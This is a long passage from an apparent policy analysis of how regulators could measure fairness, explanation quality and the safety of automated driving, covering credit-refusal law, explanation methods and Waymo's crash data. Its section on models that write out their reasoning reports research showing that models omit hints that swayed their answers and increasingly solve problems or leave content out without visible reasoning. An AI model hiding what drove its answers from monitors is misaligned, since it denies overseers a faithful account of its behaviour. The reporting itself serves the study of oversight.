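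This dispute is about how to define the outcome. The impact ratio is easy to calculate, and the threshold of 0.8 had lasted for decades. The Justice Department rejects the premise that an unequal result can be wrong even if no one intended it. A more accurate measure would not resolve that disagreement, which is the kind Jacobs and Wallach meant when they called fairness essentially contested. Having a numerical threshold also did not protect the rule from a change of government.

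Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

The EEOC has also decided to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workers. It voted to propose the change in July 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*, and approved it in December by two votes to one. The agency had used the data for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The reports covered employees rather than applicants, so investigators could not use them to calculate a hiring model's impact ratio, but they could use them to decide where to look. Local Law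 144 also takes its race and sex categories from the federal report, so New York City may now need to define its own.

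## Whether the quality of an explanation can be tested

A rejected applicant rarely has the data on other applicants needed for a discrimination claim, but she can ask why the model rejected her. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites a survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability. As Coglianese complained, such documents leave these terms undefined. The terms cover several qualities, and a regulator would have to test each differently.

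### Faithful, intelligible and useful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its result, and intelligible if the reader understands it. It is useful if the reader can act on it, for example by correcting a mistake in the lender's records, challenging the decision or improving her chances next time.

Improving one of these qualities can damage another. A printout of every number in a neural network would be perfectly faithful, but no applicant could read it. A one-line notice is easy to read because it leaves out most of the calculation. An applicant told to repay £2,000 may have been given accurate and useful advice without learning that the model sets a stricter debt limit for her postcode than for others. *Five policy uses* warns that explanations can give a false impression that a system is free of bias.

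Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim set out three ways of evaluating explanations in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In application-grounded evaluation, people use the explanation in the real task. Loan officers might review applications with and without it while researchers count the errors they catch. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary volunteers do a simpler task, such as predicting what the model would do with a slightly different applicant. Functionally grounded evaluation scores a formal property of the explanation without testing it on people. One such property is the number of rules in the explanation, on the assumption that people find shorter explanations easier to follow.

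The last kind of test is the cheapest and would suit an inspector best, but the number of rules is only a proxy for understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have supported that type of explanation.

### One refusal and three explanations

Suppose a lender's model refuses credit to anyone who has high debt or a short credit history, and it refuses an applicant who has both. Three standard methods explain the refusal differently, even though the rule is simple and everybody can see it.

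One method removes a single factor at a time. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant who has high debt and a short credit history. If the lender changes her debt to low and runs the model again, the model still refuses her because of her short history. If the lender gives her a long history but leaves the debt high, the model refuses her because of the debt. Neither change affects the result, so the method gives each factor a weight of zero.

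Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here, the calculation starts from an applicant with neither high debt nor a short history and adds the two problems one at a time. If high debt is added first, it turns an approval into a refusal and gets a weight of 1. The short history then changes nothing and gets 0. If the short history is added first, the weights are reversed. Averaging over both orders gives each factor a weight of one half.

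A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed using such explanations for automated decisions. For example, an applicant who was refused credit might be told that she would have got it only if both her debt and her credit history had been different.

| Method | Question it answers | Answer for this applicant |
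|---|---|---|
| Removing one factor | Would changing this factor alone have changed the decision? | No, for either factor |
| Shapley values | How much of the difference between her and an applicant with neither problem should each factor account for? | One half each |
| Counterfactual | What would have had to change for her to get credit? | Both factors |

All three answers are correct. If she had only had high debt, the three methods would all have pointed to the debt alone. They differ here because the two factors overlap. Let D be 1 for high debt and H be 1 for a short history, with 0 otherwise. The model's output, where 1 means refusal, is then

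refusal = D + H − D × H

The last term stops the sum from reaching 2 when an applicant has both problems. Removing a factor removes both its own contribution of 1 and the whole correction, so its score is 1 − 1 = 0. Shapley values split the correction between the two factors, so each scores 1 − ½ = ½. *GRANITE* (2026) describes this difference as one of two main sources of disagreement between methods. The other is how a method treats factors that tend to occur together, as high debt and missed payments might.

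Even two analysts who use Shapley values can get different numbers. Suppose the lender refuses 60 per cent of all applicants, and one analyst compares this applicant with the average applicant instead of with an applicant who has neither problem. The two factors then account only for the difference between 60 and 100 per cent, so each gets 0.2 instead of 0.5.

*GRANITE* proposes dividing applicants into groups within which the methods agree. The lender could separate applicants with short histories from those with long ones. The model refuses everyone in the short-history group, so debt has no effect there under either weighting method. But the lender could just as well group applicants by debt, and then the same applicant would be told that her history had no effect. Grouping makes the weights agree but doesn't settle which explanation she should get.

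A regulator's rule requiring "accurate weights" would therefore have to specify the calculation and the comparison. The choice also matters to the applicant, since weights of one half might lead her to think that repaying her debt would get her halfway to a loan.

### Disagreement between explanation methods

Real models have many more factors, and researchers have measured how often methods disagree about them. The best-known study is by Krishna and colleagues (2022). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that they compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the factors in the same order of importance, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

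*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of this disagreement is like that in the credit example. Many of the methods compute different quantities, "so it would be strange if they agreed". It recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same factors and use the same comparison before concluding that one is wrong. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method of this type can have all of a short list of desirable properties, including a form of faithfulness. As with the fairness theorems, a regulator could still pick one method, but would have to give up at least one of these properties.

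Some disagreement between explanations comes from bias in the methods that produce them. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines six methods that score how much each word contributed to a language model's decision. A method may systematically favour particular words, or words in particular positions, regardless of how the model used them. The paper illustrates this with artificial sequences of full stops and commas.

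An explanation depends on the choice of model as well as the choice of explanation method. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models across 24 datasets and found that the factors identified as important could differ substantially between models with identical predictions. Explanations were largely consistent between models of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. A lender could therefore change the reasons it gives for refusals by switching to another type of model, even if it still refused the same people.

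*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary, because different models can make the same decisions for different reasons. It calls this the Rashomon problem. Suppose that in a lender's records the people with short credit histories are the same people who rent their homes. One model might use credit history and another might use renting. Both would make the same decisions on those records, but a faithful explanation of one could be wrong for the other. The paper also argues that explanations added after training cannot be guaranteed to be faithful, because ordinary training rewards good predictions without tying them to variables that people could use as reasons. Such explanations can still be faithful, but somebody has to check whether they are.

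People who use explanation methods at work have no reliable way of choosing between them. According to *Five policy uses*, data scientists tend to prefer methods that seem more consistent, more recent or closer to their own intuition. Researchers have proposed metrics for scoring explanations, but those metrics rest on different ideas of explainability and, like the methods themselves, can give conflicting results.

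### Whether explanations help people decide

A regulator might avoid these difficulties by asking only whether people make better decisions with an explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants. In the main task, people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model used two facts about each flat for some participants and eight for others. Some could see how the model combined the facts, while others saw only the facts and the result. The models all made the same predictions.

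Participants who saw the inner workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting what it would do, but the researchers did not find that people followed its predictions more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information overwhelmed them. The transparent model would therefore have scored better than the opaque one on a human-grounded test of understanding, but worse on a test of whether people caught errors.

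Bansal and colleagues reached a similar result in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), which used three sets of questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants did better with the AI's help than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

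*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release about research from University College Dublin, reports that explaining how the AI reached its decision significantly increased people's trust in court rulings that went against them and reduced their intention to appeal. This is an improvement if the rulings are correct, but an explanation that discourages someone from appealing a wrong ruling does harm. A standard that measured trust or satisfaction could therefore reward firms for explanations that keep people from contesting bad decisions.

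### Models that write out their reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is usually easy to read and may look like a record of how the model reached its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but adds that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may become less effective as developers change how they build models.

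Researchers can test whether a written explanation omits something important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it. The team then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now well out of date, but the experiment shows that a clear, plausible account can omit the factor that changed the result. A credit notice with the same flaw would omit a principal reason for refusal.

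OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) examines what makes written reasoning more or less informative. It measures how well a model solves problems without writing any steps, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that became better at predicting text during initial training were also better at reasoning without written steps. Later training that rewarded good answers, and training on text produced by other models, could increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures "imperfect proxies" for how easily people can monitor a model, but concludes that monitoring through written reasoning will get harder as models become more capable.

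The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reported similar trends on 2 December 2026. AISI says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

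One of the tests asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. Each problem's difficulty was the estimated time a strong competition student would need to solve it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

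If a model could solve a problem only by writing out the steps, an inspector would have some reason to think that the steps mattered to the answer. That reason weakens as models solve harder problems without them. The written steps may still be true, but a regulator would need a test, such as the one with hints, before accepting them as a faithful explanation.

### What the law requires

Britain left explainability out of its principles for automated driving, but American and European law give people a right to some explanation when a lender refuses them credit. In the United States, lenders' duty to explain comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it. According to *Five policy uses*, the duty is meant to help people improve their credit or correct errors, and to discourage discrimination by making lenders give reasons.

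A lender must give specific reasons for a refusal, such as "length of employment" or "limited credit experience". The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered and include every principal one. The lender does not have to describe exactly how each factor affected the application. Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, but this limits only the length of an explanation and does not measure its quality.

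The official commentary accepts various ways of choosing the reasons. For example, the lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. In the credit example, a notice that listed high debt and a short history would probably comply. But the lender need not warn the applicant that fixing only one of them would lead to another refusal. Some analysts complain that such notices rarely help people to act.

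The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces Regulation B, has changed its attitude to algorithms between administrations. Under the first Trump administration, it emphasised that the rules were flexible enough for AI. In May 2022, under President Biden, it said that lenders could not use technology too complicated to understand as an excuse, and that explanations taken from an approximate copy of a model might not be accurate enough. *Five policy uses* reports that Regulation B had already made lenders cautious and may have led them to prefer models that are easier to interpret. The duty can thus affect which models firms build even without a measured level of explainability.

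The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that the refusal was based on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and that the customer wanted to know how the firm had reached that assessment. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the person responsible for such a decision must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data the firm used and how.

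The court said that neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step in the calculation would be enough, so it rejected explanations that are faithful but unintelligible. It also suggested that a firm might satisfy the duty by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the court did not set a test for whether a customer has understood the explanation, or say what share of customers must understand it.

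Germany's top civil court made similar demands of SCHUFA, a credit bureau, in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data and cannot refuse simply by calling its methods a trade secret. A court in Dresden must rehear four cases, so it is not yet clear how much detail SCHUFA will have to give. For a score that adds up points, the weights are the points. If factors overlap, as they do in the credit example, a court would need to specify which kind of weight it wants.

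The EU's AI Act also creates a right to explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system of a kind listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment and access to essential services. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

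The law firm Steptoe describes the explanation as a basis for people to exercise their rights, and a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry says it is often needed before someone can claim compensation or go to court. Both descriptions treat usefulness as the goal, but Article 86 provides no way to measure it.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, as the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) confirms. It is less clear when the article will take effect in practice, because the amending law, available on EUR-Lex, kept that date but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Until then, a firm could argue that no such system counts as high-risk. Even after that date, the Act will generally apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use only if the systems' designs change significantly,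 though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the older data protection right may limit Article 86's effect.

These laws all specify a kind of information but set no measure or threshold for its quality. The amendment to the AI Act goes further on a related duty, staff understanding of AI. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, firms must now support that understanding but need not guarantee "any specific level" of it.

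### Testing whether people can act on an explanation

A regulator who wanted a tightly specified standard could start by testing whether explanations are useful. A credit regulator could give people a refusal notice and see what they do with it, just as the Consumer Product Safety Commission gave adults child-resistant caps to see whether they could open them. This would be a human-grounded test in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, or an application-grounded one if the people were real applicants.

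In the credit example, the regulator might recruit 100 people who resemble the lender's customers. Each would read the notice and say whether lower debt, a longer history, both or neither would have led to approval. An inspector can find the right answer by changing the applicant's details and running the lender's model again. The regulator could require 85 correct answers out of 100, compared with about 25 if everyone guessed. A notice that only listed "high debt" and "short credit history" might fail, since many readers would think that fixing one was enough. It would be much more likely to pass if it said that both had to change.

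This design avoids much of the argument about methods, because the regulator has to judge only whether the reader correctly understands what would change the decision. It need not decide whether Shapley values are better than removing one factor. Rerunning the model also partly tests whether the notice is faithful to it, and the inspector need not understand the model's design to do this.

The regulator would need a different task to test whether a notice helps people contest a decision. It could put an error into half of the files, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else, and ask participants whether they would challenge the refusal. A good notice would lead most people with a faulty file to object and most people with a correct file to accept the result. The regulator would have to count both, as the FDA did in the eye test, so that a firm could not pass with a notice that made everybody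 appeal.

The standard would still not cover every problem. The applicant whose postcode brings a stricter debt limit could receive an accurate notice about how much to repay and never learn that the limit is looser elsewhere, so a regulator would need a separate test for discrimination. An applicant may also know what to change but be unable to change it soon, as with a short credit history, and the lender may replace the model before she applies again. Unless the regulator varied the cases, firms might write notices that suit the panel's questions but confuse people who have other problems.

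The test need not be too expensive, because lenders could run it on each common type of notice instead of every letter. It would be much harder to write for a language model that gives open-ended advice, because such a model has no limited set of recorded inputs that an inspector can change one by one.

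## Whether safety can be measured before a system is in wide use

A credit regulator could find out within weeks whether people understand a refusal notice, but nobody can find out that quickly how often a driverless car will kill someone. Death is a much clearer outcome than understanding. Police, hospitals and insurers record deaths and serious injuries, and hardly anyone disputes that fewer are better. But these outcomes are rare. Human drivers in the United States travel roughly 90 million miles for every road death. A regulator could easily set a maximum death rate for an automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that do the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. It would then need data from an enormous number of miles to tell whether a system met that limit.

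### How far a car must drive without a death

Suppose that a system causes deaths at a steady rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is

e^(−rn)

A fleet with no deaths may be safe, or it may have been lucky. To limit the part played by luck, a regulator can look for the rate at which so clean a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

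After three million miles without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as one per million miles, which is the 95 per cent upper bound.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far a fleet must drive to bring this bound down to the human rate, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's whole fleet at the time had 55 cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

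The American figure has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, though the rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than the full-year rate. Great Britain had 1,538 road deaths in 2025, according to Highways' *Official figures show patchy progress road safety*. *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2025* puts traffic at 342.6 billion vehicle miles, which gives 0.45 deaths per 100 million miles.

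| Human drivers | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| United States, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million | 12 years |
| United States, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million | 13 years |
| Great Britain, 2025 | 0.45 | 667 million | 30 years |

The lower the death rate among human drivers, the farther automated cars must be driven to show that they match it. Britain has declined to set a numerical target for automated driving, but if it had chosen its own drivers' death rate, a firm would need to test its cars over nearly two and a half times the distance required to show that they match the American rate.

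These distances are minimums because they assume no deaths. A single death raises the upper bound on the death rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which increases the distance required in the American test from 275 million miles to 435 million. Passing would show only that a fleet is probably no deadlier than human drivers.

Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. If r₀ is the human rate and r₁ the system's true rate, Kalra and Paddock give the distance as

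n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(r₀ − r₁))²

The first number in the brackets comes from requiring 95 per cent confidence, and the second from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so small improvements take far more miles to confirm. A system that halved the death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles. One that was 20 per cent safer than people would need 11 billion, and one that was 5 per cent safer would need 215 billion, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

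Injuries and minor crashes are far more common, so the same tests are much shorter.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent lower than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

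Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because they are calculated as if the rate for human drivers were fixed and exactly known. The fatality rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better cars. The injury and crash rates are even less certain, because many injuries and crashes go unreported. A regulator could shorten the test by accepting a system that might be slightly worse than human drivers, but it would have to defend that choice after the system's first fatal crash.

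### What software engineers already knew

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before driverless taxis were in service. By the early 1990s, software was controlling airliners, and authorities wanted catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that no practical amount of testing could confirm such a rate. By the calculation above, confirming it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand computers running at once.

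Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority output. If three versions each fail in one hour out of a thousand, and they fail independently, all three will fail together in one hour out of a billion. But experiments had found that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Proving that the versions were independent would take as much testing as proving the whole system reliable.

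Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a clean record says about the future. Someone who begins with no idea of the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, should put the chance of another s hours without one at

t/(t + s)

A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another year without failing. The formula also works for miles. Someone with no other evidence would need a record of 1.9 billion miles without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that the system will complete the next 100 million without one.

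Safety is easier to measure in advance for cars than for airliners, because human driving sets a much lower standard. Assuming a speed of 25 miles per hour, the 2013 American road death rate was about one per 3.7 million hours of driving, roughly 270 times the rate that aviation authorities would accept. A large fleet of cars can drive for that long, but a flight-control computer can't realistically be run for three billion hours before it carries passengers.

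### When the count has to start again

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. But firms keep changing the software, and an update that corrects one fault can introduce another. Millions of miles driven in Phoenix are also little evidence of how a car will handle snow in Denver or driving on the left in London. In July 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was preparing to remove the human specialist from its cars in Denver and three other cities, and was testing its sixth-generation system in a new Hyundai model.

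A cautious regulator might restart the count of miles after every significant change. Waymo's published totals rose by about 49 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, the company would need nearly 17 months on a single version to reach 275 million miles, and it would probably have replaced that version by then. If the regulator never restarted the count, it would credit new software with the record of software no longer in use.

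Researchers have proposed using old evidence without treating it as fully equivalent to new evidence. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a co-author of later work on the RAND problem objects that nobody builds a car and then judges it by mileage alone. Engineers have reasons to trust a car before it leaves the factory, and the co-author argues for asking how much driving adds to those reasons. The co-author concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on one's initial confidence.

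The same driving record can support different conclusions, depending on what a regulator already believed about the engineering. Suppose that a new version of a driving system is either good, averaging 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, averaging 3. It then drives 100 million miles without a death. A regulator who began 90 per cent sure that the version was good should now put the chance that it is bad at less than 1 per cent, while one who began undecided should put it at nearly 6 per cent. If the firm supplies the starting belief, it partly determines the result of its own assessment.

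### What Waymo's record has made measurable

RAND's argument was about proving safety before release. Waymo has since driven far enough with paying passengers to settle some questions that no test fleet could. It passed one million miles with nobody behind the wheel in early 2023. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) analysed the first 7.14 million in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*. A later peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, and Waymo had reached 220.6 million by March 2026.

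The 56.7-million-mile study took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires companies to file. For the human benchmark, the researchers used police records to count passenger-vehicle crashes on surface streets in the cities where Waymo operated, then divided the count by official estimates of the miles those vehicles had driven. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drove most. They also raised the human injury figure to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that, by an official estimate, are never reported to police.

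eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians than the benchmark, 82 per cent fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists, and 96 per cent fewer at intersections. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85 per cent less frequent. That last estimate was imprecise because Waymo had been in so few of them, and its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 39 to 99 per cent.

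Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used a different measure in a study of 25.3 million miles: liability claims, which people make when they want a driver's insurer to pay for damage or injury. The baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles of human driving. At human rates, Waymo could have expected 78 claims for property damage and 26 for injury, but it had nine and two, reductions of 88 and 92 per cent. Claims give an outside check on the crash reports because the injured person decides whether to make one. But some claims take years to settle, and a crash for which nobody blames the car may never produce one.

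Waymo's newest total is more than 270 million miles, up to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, or 841 fewer, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. A reduction of 841, or 82 per cent, implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers. Chance affects a count of 185 by only about 15 per cent either way, so any remaining doubt about the injury-crash figure is mostly about the benchmark and the data.

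Several objections to the benchmark have some merit. Waymo's cars are newer than the average car and may drive at different hours or in different weather. Swiss Re partly addressed the difference in age by also comparing Waymo with recent models only, and the reductions shrank slightly, to 86 and 90 per cent. If the 2026 figure includes the same 32 per cent correction for unreported crashes, removing it would lower the reduction in injury crashes from 82 to about 74 per cent. But the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo to be no better than human drivers, and none of these objections implies an error close to that size.

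Comparisons of minor crashes are less reliable. A driverless-taxi company must report minor collisions that two human drivers would settle between themselves without reporting, so a simple count would make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's *First million rider-only miles* (2023) therefore suggests comparing only the kinds of crash that human drivers normally report. It also recommends matching road type, traffic, weather and hours of operation.

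The data come largely from Waymo. NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but Waymo supplies the mileage, and its employees wrote the main studies. An error in the mileage would change every crash rate. The latest analysis covers five metropolitan areas, although Waymo was already serving more than ten cities. Waymo's results also don't show how safe a competitor's software is.

Waymo's data do not yet settle the question about deaths. Its cars have driven just under the 275 million miles that would have been enough with no deaths, and they have been in fatal crashes. In one, in January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. If the record contained just two deaths, whoever was at fault, the upper bound would be about 6.3 divided by 270 million, or 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more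 than twice the national rate. The true rate is probably far lower, but that is an inference from the large fall in serious injuries. Waymo calls its data "unequivocal", which is fair for injuries on the streets it analysed but too strong for deaths.

### Recalls and investigations

A low average crash rate can hide a specific fault, and every car in a fleet may share it. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. The software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo issued a recall, which consisted of a software update to correct the fault.

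In a more serious case, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that were letting children on or off, although American drivers must stop for them. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo had begun updating its software. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, then opened its own inquiry.

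The bus violations would barely have shown in the injury statistics, because the cars had not hit any children. The district found them by reviewing video from its bus cameras. A regulator that watched only the crash rate would have had to wait for a child to get hurt, so regulators need reports of dangerous behaviour as well as harm.

### Tracks, simulations and near misses

Before release, a regulator has to rely on substitutes for real crashes. One way to see what they leave out is to divide the expected harm per mile into situations:

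harm per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + u

Each f is how often a situation arises, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, and each p is the chance that the car causes harm in that situation. The last term, u, is the harm from situations nobody thought to list.

A track test estimates p with a real car, real brakes and a dummy in place of the child. It can be very realistic, but nobody can repeat it often enough. The rule of three applies here too, so after 300 runs without a collision the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. If the situation arises once in 100,000 miles, this hazard alone could cause up to ten collisions per 100 million miles. The estimate is also valid only if the firm has not tuned its software to the track, as Volkswagen tuned its engines to laboratory emissions tests.

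Simulation removes the limit on repetition, since a computer can run the scene millions of times while varying conditions such as the child's speed or the wetness of the road. The results depend on the simulated sensors, tyres and people behaving like real ones, and running more simulations does not correct an error in how the pedestrians are modelled.

In one study, Waymo simulated 72 real fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers, and the software avoided most of them. This is useful evidence about how the software handles the mistakes that people make, but it cannot measure mistakes that only a machine would make, such as misjudging a truck on tow, because human crash records do not contain them.

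The same assumptions affect judgments about a single crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14, according to its model. The comparison may well be right, but it depends on the model's assumption about how quickly a person would notice the child and brake.

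The third substitute is near misses, which researchers use because they happen much more often than crashes. A common measure is time to collision, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Researchers also count how often a car brakes hard or a human test driver takes over. To estimate a death rate from any of these measures, they must assume that the ratio of near misses to deaths is stable.

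That ratio may differ between people and machines. A computer that reacts quickly could follow another car at a distance that would be reckless for a person, and so record many harmless near misses. A computer that fails to detect a pedestrian will not brake hard or swerve, so its most dangerous fault may produce no recorded near misses before a crash. Takeovers have a further weakness as a measure, because someone must work out what the car would have done if the test driver had not intervened.

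Injuries are a better guide to deaths, but using them requires a similar assumption. In RAND's figures, American drivers had about 70 reported injuries for each death. If Waymo's crashes had the same mix of severity as human drivers' crashes, 82 per cent fewer injury crashes would mean 82 per cent fewer deaths. Waymo's mix is milder, since serious crashes fell by more than injury crashes as a whole, but it could be more severe on motorways, where speeds are higher.

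None of the three methods estimates u. Driving on public roads with a human ready to take over is the main way to discover unlisted situations before release, and the rarest situations are the most likely to be missed.

### What a regulator can know at approval

At approval, a regulator can know how a system performs in the situations someone has listed, to the extent that the tracks and simulations are realistic. After a few million supervised miles, it can also have a rough idea of how often the car gets into trouble. The regulator cannot know the death rate, and if the system changes often, it may never know the death rate of the version on the road.

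A regulator that limits the first release can learn the injury rate fairly soon afterwards. If it approves a hundred cars, they might together drive about 22 million miles in a year. At the human rate they would have about 17 reported injuries, so four or five would be strong evidence that they were safer than human drivers in that city. Deaths would be almost uninformative, because the expected number at the human rate is 0.24, and a fleet four times as deadly as human drivers would still have a better than one-in-three chance of finishing the year without a death.

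The small fleet also limits the damage from a wrong approval, since about one death would be expected even at four times the human rate. The regulator could let the fleet grow as the injury figures came in. Firms would have to keep reporting after approval, as the UN's regulation on automated driving also requires. Besides crash reports, the regulator would need the miles driven, broken down by city, type of road and software version, so that it did not mistake a move to quieter streets for better software.

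## How safe is safe enough

Even if a regulator knew an automated car's true death rate when its maker applied for approval, it would still have to decide what rate to accept. Governments faced the same question with nuclear reactors, aircraft and factories long before software. They can accept the level of risk that people already live with, require firms to reduce risk as far as is reasonable, or set a numerical limit.

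### Risks people already accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, the American engineer Chauncey Starr (1969) tried to infer from people's behavior how much risk is acceptable. He assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between the dangers and benefits of established technologies by trial and error. He estimated how many deaths each activity caused per hour of exposure and compared this with its benefit in dollars. People seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from ones they could not easily avoid, such as living with electric power. They also accepted more risk where the benefits were larger.

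The weakness of this method is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative. For example, if commuters drive because there is no bus service, their driving doesn't show that they accept the number of deaths on the road.

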